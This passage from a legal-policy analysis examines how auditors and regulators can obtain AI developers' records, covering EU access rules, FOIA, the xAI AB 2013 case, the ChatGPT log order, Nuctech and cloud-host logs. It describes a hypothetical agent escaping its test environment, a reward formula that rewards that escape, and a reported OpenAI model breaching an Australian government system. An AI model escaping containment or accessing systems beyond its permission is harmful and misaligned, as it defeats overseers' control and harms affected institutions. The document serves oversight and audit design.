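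The accused company gets redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings. Under Article 8, a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, except the authorities' internal papers. They can't be employees of the accused company or pass on what they read, and they can use it only in those proceedings or related ones. The Commission can require them to read some of it on its premises. If one of them takes a job with the accused company or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation, both the adviser and the accused company must tell the Commission.

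In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers if the likely harm to its supplier outweighs its importance to the defence.

Under Article 9(2), anyone who volunteers a document to the Commission agrees that the Commission may grant others access to it. Suppose Fennick Testing sends the Commission its private test questions to show that Ostrel's model is dangerous. If the Commission opens proceedings against Ostrel, Ostrel's outside experts may be able to read the questions. The experts would have to keep them from Ostrel's engineers, but Fennick would no longer control who sees them. Fennick could instead send only the results at first and hold back the questions until the Commission asks for them.

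Articles 8 and 9 cover only documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings that could end in a fine. They govern who else may see those documents, but don't give a developer grounds to withhold them from the Commission. Article 78 protects information supplied in response to the requests the Commission has sent so far.

### Secrets held by US agencies

American companies often object that whatever they give the government may become public. Federal law makes this fairly unlikely.

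The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Officials who break this law can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act doesn't cover private auditors or the staff of a state attorney general, who have to keep secrets under other rules, such as a contract or state law.

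Journalists and rivals can ask federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, courts usually asked whether releasing the information would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

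The court did not decide whether such an assurance is required, so a careful developer would get one in writing before sharing anything with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record to withhold it under an exemption such as this one. A separate law exempts from disclosure material that the Federal Trade Commission compels a company to produce in an investigation of possible violations.

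*Argus Leader* makes it harder for the public to learn what developers tell the government, but it also weakens developers' case for withholding information from the government. If Ostrel has always kept its reward formula private and an agency promises to do the same, Ostrel would struggle to argue that giving the agency the formula amounts to publishing it.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

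The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to sell them. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

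The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. The court held that disclosing data submitted from 1978 on was not a taking, because Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose it and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but couldn't block the law.

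xAI is now using this argument against California's AB 2013. The law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026, including its sources and size, how they cleaned it and whether it contains personal information. It also applies to models released since 2022. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, unlike SB 53, California's safety law.

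xAI sued in December 2025 and published a brief summary the next day, which it said gave away no secrets. It argues that a fuller one would. Its bolder claim is that California is simply seizing its property. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won such a claim over trade secrets. xAI's more conventional claim is that the law interferes too much with its property. To decide this, a court weighs the economic damage to xAI, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

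Writing before the ruling, Hattingh doubted that a summary would reveal much. A company that had invented a better way to filter data could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. But Hattingh conceded that disclosure only to regulators might satisfy part of the public interest. This is xAI's best point on the merits, because making a secret public destroys it, and a law that requires this needs a justification.

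In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's description of its secrets too general. The company had argued that differences between datasets matter commercially, but it hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its separate argument that the law violates its freedom of speech, but this wasn't enough to suspend the law.

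xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief, it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law regulates only commercial speech. The campaign group behind CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of 2026. Judge Bernal's order is the latest reported ruling, and it decided only that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win.

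The order's reasoning about evidence will probably help auditors more than its result. A company that wants a court to protect its secrets has to identify them more specifically than "our training data." A takings claim against an auditor's access should also be harder to win than xAI's, because the trade secret survives if the auditor keeps it confidential, though no court has yet decided that question for frontier AI. *Monsanto* suggests that lawmakers should announce access rules early and avoid promising more confidentiality than they mean to give. Illinois passed its audit law well before the first audits, so developers there can't easily claim that the access surprised them.

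### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

American courts do not give trade secrets absolute protection from discovery. A party that wants to withhold one usually has to show that the information is secret and that disclosure could do harm. The other side then has to show that it needs the information for the case, and the judge weighs that need against the possible harm. The judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may read the material and what they may do with it. The strictest version is often "attorneys' eyes only", which lets outside lawyers and approved experts read a document but does not let the lawyers' clients read it.

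The most important dispute of this kind over AI logs arose in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. OpenAI objected on grounds of user privacy, not trade secrecy, but the court had to answer much the same questions about whether the publishers needed the logs, who would see them and whether a narrower disclosure would be enough.

In May 2024 the publishers asked for ChatGPT logs related to their articles, to test their claim that the chatbot reproduced their work. OpenAI (2025) said in its November objection that it compresses old conversations and can't search their text without decompressing them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. They picked the conversations from a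 list of dates and similar details, and OpenAI began to decompress them and remove identifying information.

In October 2025, the publishers wanted the whole sample, but OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the conversations related to their articles. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and she later refused to reconsider.

OpenAI had three main objections. The publishers had requested only logs related to their articles. The judge hadn't discussed whether producing everything was proportionate. And by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations (200 to 1,200) were likely to be relevant. The rest could include people's questions about their finances, immigration status or relationships. OpenAI added that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over a set of its own chat logs.

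Judge Wang compared the case with one in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records to music publishers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the judge there never had to consider users' privacy. This distinction seems fair. In December, OpenAI (2025) filed a second objection, which also challenged an order to give the logs to another group of plaintiffs in the litigation.

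District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that three safeguards were enough to protect users: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order covered the material. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Judge Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people recorded in that case because they had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily.

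He also agreed that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. Similarly, if Ostrel says that the March escape was a rare exception, its auditor has a good reason to see ordinary transcripts as well as the one from the escape.

OpenAI also lost on its narrower alternative. Judge Stein held that no authority required Judge Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's. The National Law Review points out that a company that runs the search itself also controls the tools and the definition of a match, so the other side can't check what the search missed. This is the best reason for an auditor to distrust a developer's offer to search its own data.

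The ruling is a limited precedent. Judge Stein could overturn Judge Wang's orders only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he didn't have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing. A court can also punish a lawyer who leaks, whereas a developer may only be able to sue an auditor for damages under their contract. But if a protective order is enough for a court to give 20 million conversations to lawyers for the publishers suing OpenAI, a developer should find it hard to argue that no safeguards would be enough for an independent auditor.

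In March 2026, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers have since accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its data, which OpenAI denies (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

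### Redactions under the state safety laws

Under SB 53, a developer can redact its published safety framework and reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

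This is a sensible rule for publication, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions. A reader who sees that Ostrel removed two paragraphs about its monitoring "to protect trade secrets" can't tell whether they contained a clever detection method or an admission that the monitoring had failed. California's attorney general could investigate, but would first need reason to suspect that the redaction was improper. Hattingh thinks that exempting trade secrets makes SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act safer from challenges like xAI's, but also creates new problems.

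Illinois's SB 315 also lets developers redact what they publish, but it requires them to give their auditor the unredacted versions. Ostrel therefore can't cite trade secrecy to keep those two paragraphs from its auditor. The auditor is the only outsider certain to be able to compare the two versions. The Act doesn't explicitly require auditors to judge the redactions, but a good auditor would say in its report if Ostrel had removed something that wasn't secret.

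The reward-design documents are a harder case because Ostrel never published them in any form. To get them, the auditor has to rely on its right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act has no trade-secret exception to that right, so the dispute should be about whether the documents are reasonably necessary.

### Ostrel's reward documents

The auditor first asks Ostrel for a list of the folder's contents, with a reason for each part it wants to withhold. The four requirements in Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation make a good template, even for an audit in Illinois. The claim "page 12 contains penalty weights that a rival could copy" is much easier to assess than the claim that the whole folder is proprietary.

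Suppose the list shows that Ostrel scored its agents in the March training runs with this formula:

R = C − 0.1V

C is 1 if the agent completed its task and 0 if it didn't. V is the number of times a monitor caught it breaking a rule. An agent that stops because it can't finish its task within the rules scores 0. An agent that leaves its test environment, finishes the task and gets caught once scores 0.9. Training would therefore favour the escape, although Ostrel could truthfully tell the auditor that it penalises rule-breaking. If the penalty were 2 instead of 0.1, the escaping agent would score −1 and training would discourage the escape.

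The auditor's conclusion depends on the size of the penalty, so a summary stating only that penalties exist wouldn't be enough. Neither would the transcripts, which record what the agent did but may not show how Ostrel scored it. The auditor therefore needs the formula, but these reasons don't establish a need for everything else in the folder.

| Part of the folder | Is it likely to be a trade secret? | What the auditor gets | What the public report can include |
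|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that agents earn points for finishing tasks | No; other developers do the same | A copy | The statement |
| The formula and penalty for the March runs | Probably | The full text, on Ostrel's machines | Whether finishing a task outweighed the penalty, without the numbers |
| A cheap method for generating training tasks | Yes | Nothing at first; samples of the tasks if they seem to have encouraged escapes | A note that the auditor did not review the method |
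| An engineer's warning that the scoring favours rule-breaking | Probably not | A copy, with a consistent code in place of her name | The warning, its date and what Ostrel did about it |

Ostrel might offer to keep the formula to itself and score examples that the auditor supplies. This resembles the Court of Justice's suggestion of telling the Austrian woman how different data would have changed her result. The auditor could compare the scores for a transcript in which an agent stops and one in which it escapes. This could work well and would protect the formula, but the auditor would need proof that Ostrel was using the scorer from the March runs, and might not think to submit the one kind of transcript that the formula scores strangely. Letting the auditor read the one-line formula in a supervised room is simpler and exposes little more.

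Even the formula shows only what the training rewarded. To find out whether the agent learned to escape through training, the auditor also needs to know whether any agent escaped during training and got a high score. The auditor should ask for those scores in the same request, because Ostrel will find it harder to call a list of past scores a trade secret.

If the two sides still disagree, an outside arbitrator can settle the claim if the audit contract allows it. The contract should also include a deadline for Ostrel to justify a claim, after which the claim lapses. Without such terms, the auditor can report that Ostrel withheld the formula and that it therefore couldn't determine whether training had encouraged the escape. The AI Office could demand the same pages under Article 91, and Ostrel would then have to produce them. Ostrel would argue about secrecy only if the Commission proposed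 to show them to someone else.

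## Reaching records held by affiliates, cloud hosts and contractors

Ostrel Labs had the reward formula in its own files, so the auditor's only obstacle was a claim of secrecy. Other companies hold much of the remaining evidence about the March escape, including Ostrel Group's release minutes, Ostrel Cloud's network records and the first draft of Fennick Testing's report.

An authority can order Ostrel Labs to fetch these records, or it can go to the affiliate or cloud host that holds them. A private auditor has to rely on contracts.

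### Ordering the developer to fetch a record

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". The same phrase governs subpoenas to companies outside the case and the Federal Trade Commission's civil investigative demands. A company can control a document it has never held, so the reach of these demands depends on what "control" means, and federal courts disagree about that.

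Some courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the document on demand. The Ninth Circuit chose this test in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). A company suing over price-fixing wanted records from the Swiss member of the accounting network Coopers & Lybrand, so it subpoenaed the American member. The two firms shared a name and worked together, but the American firm had no legal power to make the Swiss firm hand anything over. The court thought ordering a company to produce what it has no right to obtain would often be futile.

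The federal appeals court in New York uses a looser test. Under *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), a party may have to produce documents if it has access to them and the practical ability to get them, even if it has no legal right to them.

Under the stricter test, whether Ostrel Labs controls a record could depend on its contracts. Ostrel Labs buys its computing from Ostrel Cloud, and the service agreement probably entitles it to its own account records. If Ostrel Labs's agreement with Fennick entitles it to all working papers, it controls the first draft even though Fennick has the only copy. If the agreement covers only the final report, Ostrel Labs can truthfully tell a California court that it has no right to the draft.

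A parent company can normally order a wholly owned subsidiary to hand over its files, so courts usually treat those files as under the parent's control. Anyone suing over the March escape therefore has good reason to name both Ostrel Group and Ostrel Labs as defendants.

### When a subsidiary must produce its parent's documents

A subsidiary can't give its parent orders, so courts look at how the two companies work together. In *Gerling International Insurance Co. v. Commissioner* (1988), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia described the main situations in which a subsidiary controls its parent's documents. The two companies may be separate only on paper, or the subsidiary may have acted as the parent's agent in the events behind the lawsuit. The subsidiary may also be able to get the parent's documents whenever its own business needs them, in which case it can't claim that it is unable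 to get them for an opponent in a lawsuit.

*Cooper Industries v. British Aerospace* (1984) is a clear example of the last situation. The defendant, an American company that sold and serviced aircraft made by its British affiliate, said the affiliate had the documents about the aircraft. The judge found it inconceivable that a company working on those aircraft every day couldn't get their manuals.

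On this reasoning, a US court could make Ostrel Ireland produce the technical documentation for the model it sells, because it needs that documentation to answer its customers. The reasoning wouldn't cover the transcript of an agent that escaped before Ostrel Ireland received the model, because it doesn't need that transcript. It is less clear whether Ostrel Labs would have to produce the minutes of the release meeting. If its managers attended the meeting and can open the minutes on a shared drive, it has the practical ability to produce them, though perhaps not the legal right.

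The party requesting documents normally has to prove that the other party controls them, but the other party has the facts needed to prove it. So it helps to ask early which systems the subsidiary's staff can log in to and which of the parent's documents they used last month.

### "Affiliate" in the California and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 defines affiliates by control, including control through intermediaries. The definition matters because California, like Illinois, counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer".

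Suppose Ostrel Labs earns only $60 million a year because it licenses its models cheaply to its affiliates, which earn $3 billion. It is still a large developer in both states if it also passes the computing threshold, so the group can't avoid the law by booking its income through affiliates.

Counting affiliates' revenue brings more developers under Illinois's SB 315, but it doesn't make an affiliate such as Ostrel Cloud a developer. The law requires only the developer to open records to an auditor, so the auditor can't use it to demand the network records from Ostrel Cloud or the minutes from Ostrel Group.

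The auditor could still argue that "all materials reasonably necessary" includes material that Ostrel Labs can get from its affiliates by asking. This reading is sensible for the network records, because they describe Ostrel Labs' own activity as a customer. It is weaker for the minutes, because Ostrel Group can refuse its subsidiary's request without breaking the Act. The Illinois legislature could have closed this gap by requiring a developer to obtain necessary records from companies under common control with it.

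### Nuctech's mailboxes in China

The best European guidance on records held by a foreign parent comes from a dispute between the European Commission and Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries to find out whether foreign subsidies were distorting competition in the EU. It acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which, unlike Article 92 of the AI Act, lets officials enter a company's premises.

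The inspectors asked for several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries answered that these employees were Chinese citizens and that the parent company kept their email on servers in China. The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and make the data available by 27 May.

The subsidiaries asked the EU courts to cancel the inspection decision and the later requests, and to suspend them in the meantime. To win a suspension, a company must show that it has an arguable case and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The court may also weigh the company's interests against the public's. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), Case T-284/24 R, the president of the General Court decided all three points against Nuctech.

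The subsidiaries had said that their parent should answer questions about data in China, but they never explained why they couldn't reach the data themselves, for instance from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. The president also reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU when their conduct is likely to affect the EU market substantially. Otherwise, companies in Europe would have a reason to store their data abroad. The subsidiaries were free to choose where to keep their email, but that didn't entitle them to refuse access to mailboxes that staff used for daily work in the EU.

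Nuctech also argued that obeying the Commission would mean breaking a Chinese state-secrets law, under which the people responsible could go to prison for up to seven years. The president accepted that such a law existed but found no evidence that any of the mailboxes contained a state secret. Nuctech had not shown that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and been refused. The risk of a fine is seldom irreparable harm, because a company can usually recover the money later.

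The Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected Nuctech's appeal (Case C-720/24 P(R)) in March 2025, mainly because Nuctech had not shown that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). Neither order definitively settles whether the Commission's demands were lawful. Nuctech lost largely because it offered assertions instead of evidence, so a company that presents evidence might do better.

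The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), published by the law firm that represents Nuctech, says that there were 21 mailboxes and that Nuctech had archived them in China before it came under any suspicion. The archiving matters because the Regulation covers information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and an employee in Warsaw may be unable to open an archived mailbox from a laptop. If the court accepts that such mailboxes are not accessible, an international group could put old records out of a regulator's reach through an ordinary archiving policy.

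Crofts (2026) reported in *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* that the judges asked whether the way Nuctech had organised its IT might undermine enforcement. Nuctech told them it had handed over data "under duress". As of mid-June 2026, the court had not ruled on the main case.

The AI Office should run into this problem less often than the subsidy inspectors did, because the AI Act lets it write directly to Ostrel Labs, the provider, wherever the company is, so it doesn't have to make Ostrel Ireland retrieve the agent's transcripts from America. The General Court's reasoning would help the AI Office most if Ostrel Labs replied that the transcripts were on another company's servers, or that American law prevented it from sending them.

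Simmons & Simmons expects the final judgment to influence the Commission's investigative powers in other fields, possibly including AI. The firm represents companies that receive such requests, but its prediction is reasonable because the judges in the subsidy case borrowed from competition law.

### China's ban on helping the Commission

On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice declared the European Commission's cross-border measures in the Nuctech case improper and barred any organisation or individual from carrying them out or assisting with them. Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026) describes this as the first use of a new Chinese regulation against foreign claims of jurisdiction.

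In a question-and-answer statement in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*, the Chinese side objected that the Commission had demanded "broad and unnecessary information" located in China. China Justice Observer reports that the Commission tried to make Chinese financial institutions hand over internal data. If so, the ban affects more than the mailboxes. A bank that has never sold anything in Europe also has much less reason than Nuctech to obey the Commission.

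The ban also gives Nuctech an explicit order to cite as evidence. In 2024 it could only describe what might happen under Chinese law. The General Court could still hold, as its president thought, that EU law decides what a company in the EU must produce. But whatever the court decides, the employees in China who would have to copy the files now face a more definite legal risk.

An American developer could be in a similar position if the US government forbade it to share a model or its records with the EU. US export controls have already delayed access to one model. The 2024 order suggests that the AI Office should then ask the developer for the exact law, the records it covers, the application for permission and the government's answer. The application matters because a developer that has never applied for permission hasn't shown that it can't comply.

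US courts can similarly order a company to produce evidence even when another country's law forbids it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence to foreign courts didn't stop an American judge from ordering a French company to do so. The judge has to consider the foreign government's interests, but these don't automatically prevail.

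### How US inspectors got to see Chinese audit papers

American regulators spent about a decade in a similar dispute over accounting. That dispute is only an analogy for AI, but it is useful because the regulators tried several methods in turn.

US law required the auditors of Chinese companies selling shares in the United States to give regulators their audit working papers on request. Many of these auditors were the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). When regulators asked for the papers, the affiliates replied that Chinese law forbade them to send the papers abroad without approval.

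In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, brought proceedings against these four affiliates and a fifth Chinese firm over documents about companies it was investigating for fraud. In January 2014 an administrative judge ruled that the four should lose the right to practise before the SEC for six months. He had little sympathy for their dilemma, because they had built their American business knowing they might one day have to refuse an SEC request for documents. The president of the General Court later made a similar point about Nuctech's choice to trade in the EU.

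The firms appealed, and the suspension never took effect. In February 2015 each of the four paid $500,000 to settle and agreed to follow set procedures for future requests. By then the SEC had begun receiving papers through China's securities regulator.

The settlement covered requests in particular investigations. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board still couldn't carry out its routine inspections of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. In December 2020 Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board couldn't fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

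In August 2022 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete, unredacted working papers, and question the staff who had done the work. Its inspectors travelled to Hong Kong that autumn to read the papers, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. In the first reports, on KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they had reviewed.

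The order of events suggests that threatening the companies' listings worked where fining their auditors hadn't. A half-million-dollar fine is small for a large accounting firm, but losing access to American investors would have hurt many of China's largest companies. The agreement also solved a problem that accounting firms couldn't solve alone, because only the Chinese government could permit what Chinese law prohibited.

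If a foreign ban blocks a regulator's request to an AI developer, the regulator may similarly need a government-to-government agreement. The agreement could let officials inspect the developer's most sensitive records in the developer's own country, much as inspectors in the audit dispute got everything they needed by reading the papers in Hong Kong.

### What a cloud host can see

Cloud hosts attract investigators because they hold copies of so many records. Whether a host can read them depends mainly on who has the encryption keys. If Ostrel Labs encrypts its weights and keeps the keys, Ostrel Cloud has only unreadable files, along with their sizes and dates. If Ostrel Cloud manages the keys as part of its service, it can technically decrypt the files, though its contract and internal controls may forbid it.

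Weights can be stored in unreadable form, but ordinary chips need them in readable form to run the model. Someone with deep enough control of the machine could then copy them from memory, unless the model runs in an enclave. Commercial hosts design their systems to prevent their own staff from doing this, so an investigator shouldn't expect a host to have readable weights ready to hand over.

Even when a cloud host can't read the files, it can usually tell which account started which machines, how many chips ran and for how long, and how much data left the network. Depending on the settings, it may also have a record of each outside address a machine contacted. For the March escape, these records could show when the agent reached the outside website and how much data it sent, but not what the files contained.

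Cloud hosts often delete logs quickly, or never create them unless the customer asks. Amazon's cloud keeps a searchable history of account-management actions for 90 days by default, and it keeps detailed records of network traffic only if the customer turns them on. If Ostrel Cloud used the same settings, a request in August would come too late to get records from March. An investigator should send the host a preservation request at the start, before negotiating over what it will produce.

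Sometimes a cloud host has logs that the developer has never seen. Amazon sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's, through a service called Bedrock. According to Amazon's documentation, the developers of those models have no access to Bedrock's logs or to what customers type into it. An auditor who studies misuse of such a model using only the developer's records could therefore miss everyone who used it through Bedrock.

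### What US law lets a host hand over

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies offering communication, storage or computing services to the public may disclose about their customers. The limits depend on whether the information is the contents of messages and files or records about the account, and on whether a prosecutor, civil agency or private litigant is seeking it.

| Record at a public cloud host | Criminal investigators | Civil agency, such as the FTC | Private litigant |
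|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of stored messages and files | With a warrant | Doubtful without the customer's consent | Only with consent |
| Customer's name, session times, assigned network addresses and payment details | With a subpoena | With a subpoena | With a subpoena |
| Other account records, such as the addresses a machine contacted | With a court order or warrant | Generally only with consent | With a subpoena |

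Civil agencies can't apply for criminal search warrants. The wording of the Stored Communications Act would let them subpoena some stored contents from a provider after notifying the customer, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant for private email. Since then, agencies have mostly requested the data from the customer instead.

A cloud host may give its non-content records to anyone except a government body, so a newspaper suing Ostrel Labs could subpoena the detailed network records, while the FTC generally could not. The FTC can instead demand the records from Ostrel Labs, which can download them from its own account or consent to their release. A judge in a lawsuit can likewise order a party to retrieve its files from the host. Outsiders have good reason to start with the developer, because its consent gives them access to more than any subpoena to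 the host would.

The 1986 Act may not cover every record in this table. It protects "communications", and courts have had little reason to decide whether a file of model weights is one. It also applies to services offered to the public, and Ostrel Cloud runs data centres only for its own group. Ostrel Cloud therefore probably falls outside the Act, and a litigant could subpoena it like any other company. The Act's restrictions would apply to the same request to Amazon or Microsoft.

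Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, a US-jurisdiction provider's legal obligation to produce data covers any such data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. Before the Act, Microsoft had refused to comply with a warrant that American prosecutors obtained for emails it kept in Ireland. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law.

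The CLOUD Act doesn't replace the need for a warrant or other valid order, although people often describe it as a general power to seize foreign data. It also gives private litigants no right to the contents of a customer's files. If an Irish affiliate of an American host kept the data, the two sides could still argue about whether the American company controlled it.

The Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers. These agreements cover serious crime, and foreign governments may not use them to target American companies. The AI Office, which conducts administrative investigations, couldn't use this route to get Ostrel Labs' files from its host.

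### Australia's inquiry into OpenAI

Australia faced this problem in the autumn of 2026. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a government system and accessed non-public statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model did not access any personal health records.

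The head of an Australian parliamentary committee that was already examining AI said on 27 September that it had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Such committees can generally summon witnesses and documents, but they have no practical way to enforce a summons against someone who stays in California.

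Kwon told the committee that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and that it now monitored models in real time during training. The new monitoring had let it warn the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian sites.

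Both companies described searches of their own records, and no one can check from their answers at a hearing which transcripts the companies searched or what they counted as a breach.

The Australian government has its own records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used official emails and texts to trace who knew about the breach and when, and found delays within the government too. The attacked website's server logs could also show what the agent requested and received. Australia can examine these records without OpenAI's permission, and they are the best starting point for the taskforce it has set up to investigate the breaches.

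Australia needs OpenAI's transcripts and alerts to learn what the agent was trying to do and whether OpenAI's monitoring detected its activity at the time, because server logs can't show either. Australia has had a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States since 2024, but it can't use the agreement to target OpenAI because OpenAI is an American company. If Australia opens a criminal case, it can formally ask American prosecutors for help, though such requests are usually slow.

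Australia could also make access a condition of doing business there. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of incidents. With a reporting law, the government would learn about breaches sooner, but it would receive another summary written by the company. If Parliament wants officials to be able to check these reports, the law should also require developers to keep the relevant logs and provide them on request.

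### A clause for affiliates, hosts and contractors

An auditor with no legal right of access needs a contract that covers every company with relevant records. European banks already have to sign such contracts with their technology suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and aims to keep banks and insurers running when their computer systems fail. Under Article 30, a contract for a critical or important service must give the financial company, an auditor it appoints and the regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier, and the right to copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations.

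Under Article 30, the supplier can't use another contract or an internal policy to limit an inspection. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on a different way to provide assurance. A supplementary EU regulation from 2025 extends the inspection rights to important subcontractors.

DORA's terms adapt well to an audit, though they don't give anyone a right to inspect an AI developer's safety records. A clause for Ostrel could read as follows.

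An audit contract can cover records held by a developer's affiliates, cloud hosts and contractors if the developer includes the audit terms in its contract with each of them, and they include the terms in their contracts with any subcontractors that have relevant records. These records are the logs, model versions, test materials and decision documents that the auditor reasonably needs to assess the claims under audit. The terms can require the developer to give the auditor, within 10 working days of signing, a list of all the companies holding such records, the classes of record each one has, and how long it keeps them. Each holder must then preserve its records from the date of signing until 12 months after the auditor's final report. It must also let the auditor, and any authority with power over the developer, inspect the records and copy what they need under agreed security rules, with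 the developer supplying any decryption keys. No other contract or company policy may limit these rights. If inspection would expose another customer's data, the holder may propose a different method, but may use it only if the auditor agrees that it provides equivalent evidence. A holder that believes a law forbids access must identify the law and the records concerned, apply for any available permission within five working days, and give the auditor a copy of the reply. The auditor may enforce the terms directly against any holder that has accepted them.

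Paragraphs 4 and 5 follow Article 30 most closely. Paragraph 6 responds to the weakness in Nuctech's case. The last sentence of paragraph 7 is important because a contract between Ostrel Labs and Fennick doesn't automatically give the auditor, as a third party, any rights. Lawyers would have to check that the contract's governing law allows this.

The clause binds only companies that accept it, and Ostrel Labs can't make its parent, Ostrel Group, accept it. Ostrel Group should therefore sign the audit contract itself. The contract would then cover the release minutes, and Ostrel Group could instruct Ostrel Cloud and Ostrel Ireland to cooperate. If Ostrel Group refuses, the auditor will at least know before starting work that it won't see the minutes, and can narrow the conclusions it promises to reach.

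Fennick might object that its working papers include test questions it also uses for other developers. Under paragraph 5, Fennick could hide the questions and let the auditor read the first draft on Fennick's premises. The auditor would need the description of the escape, the date and the changes Ostrel requested, none of which depends on the exact wording of a question.

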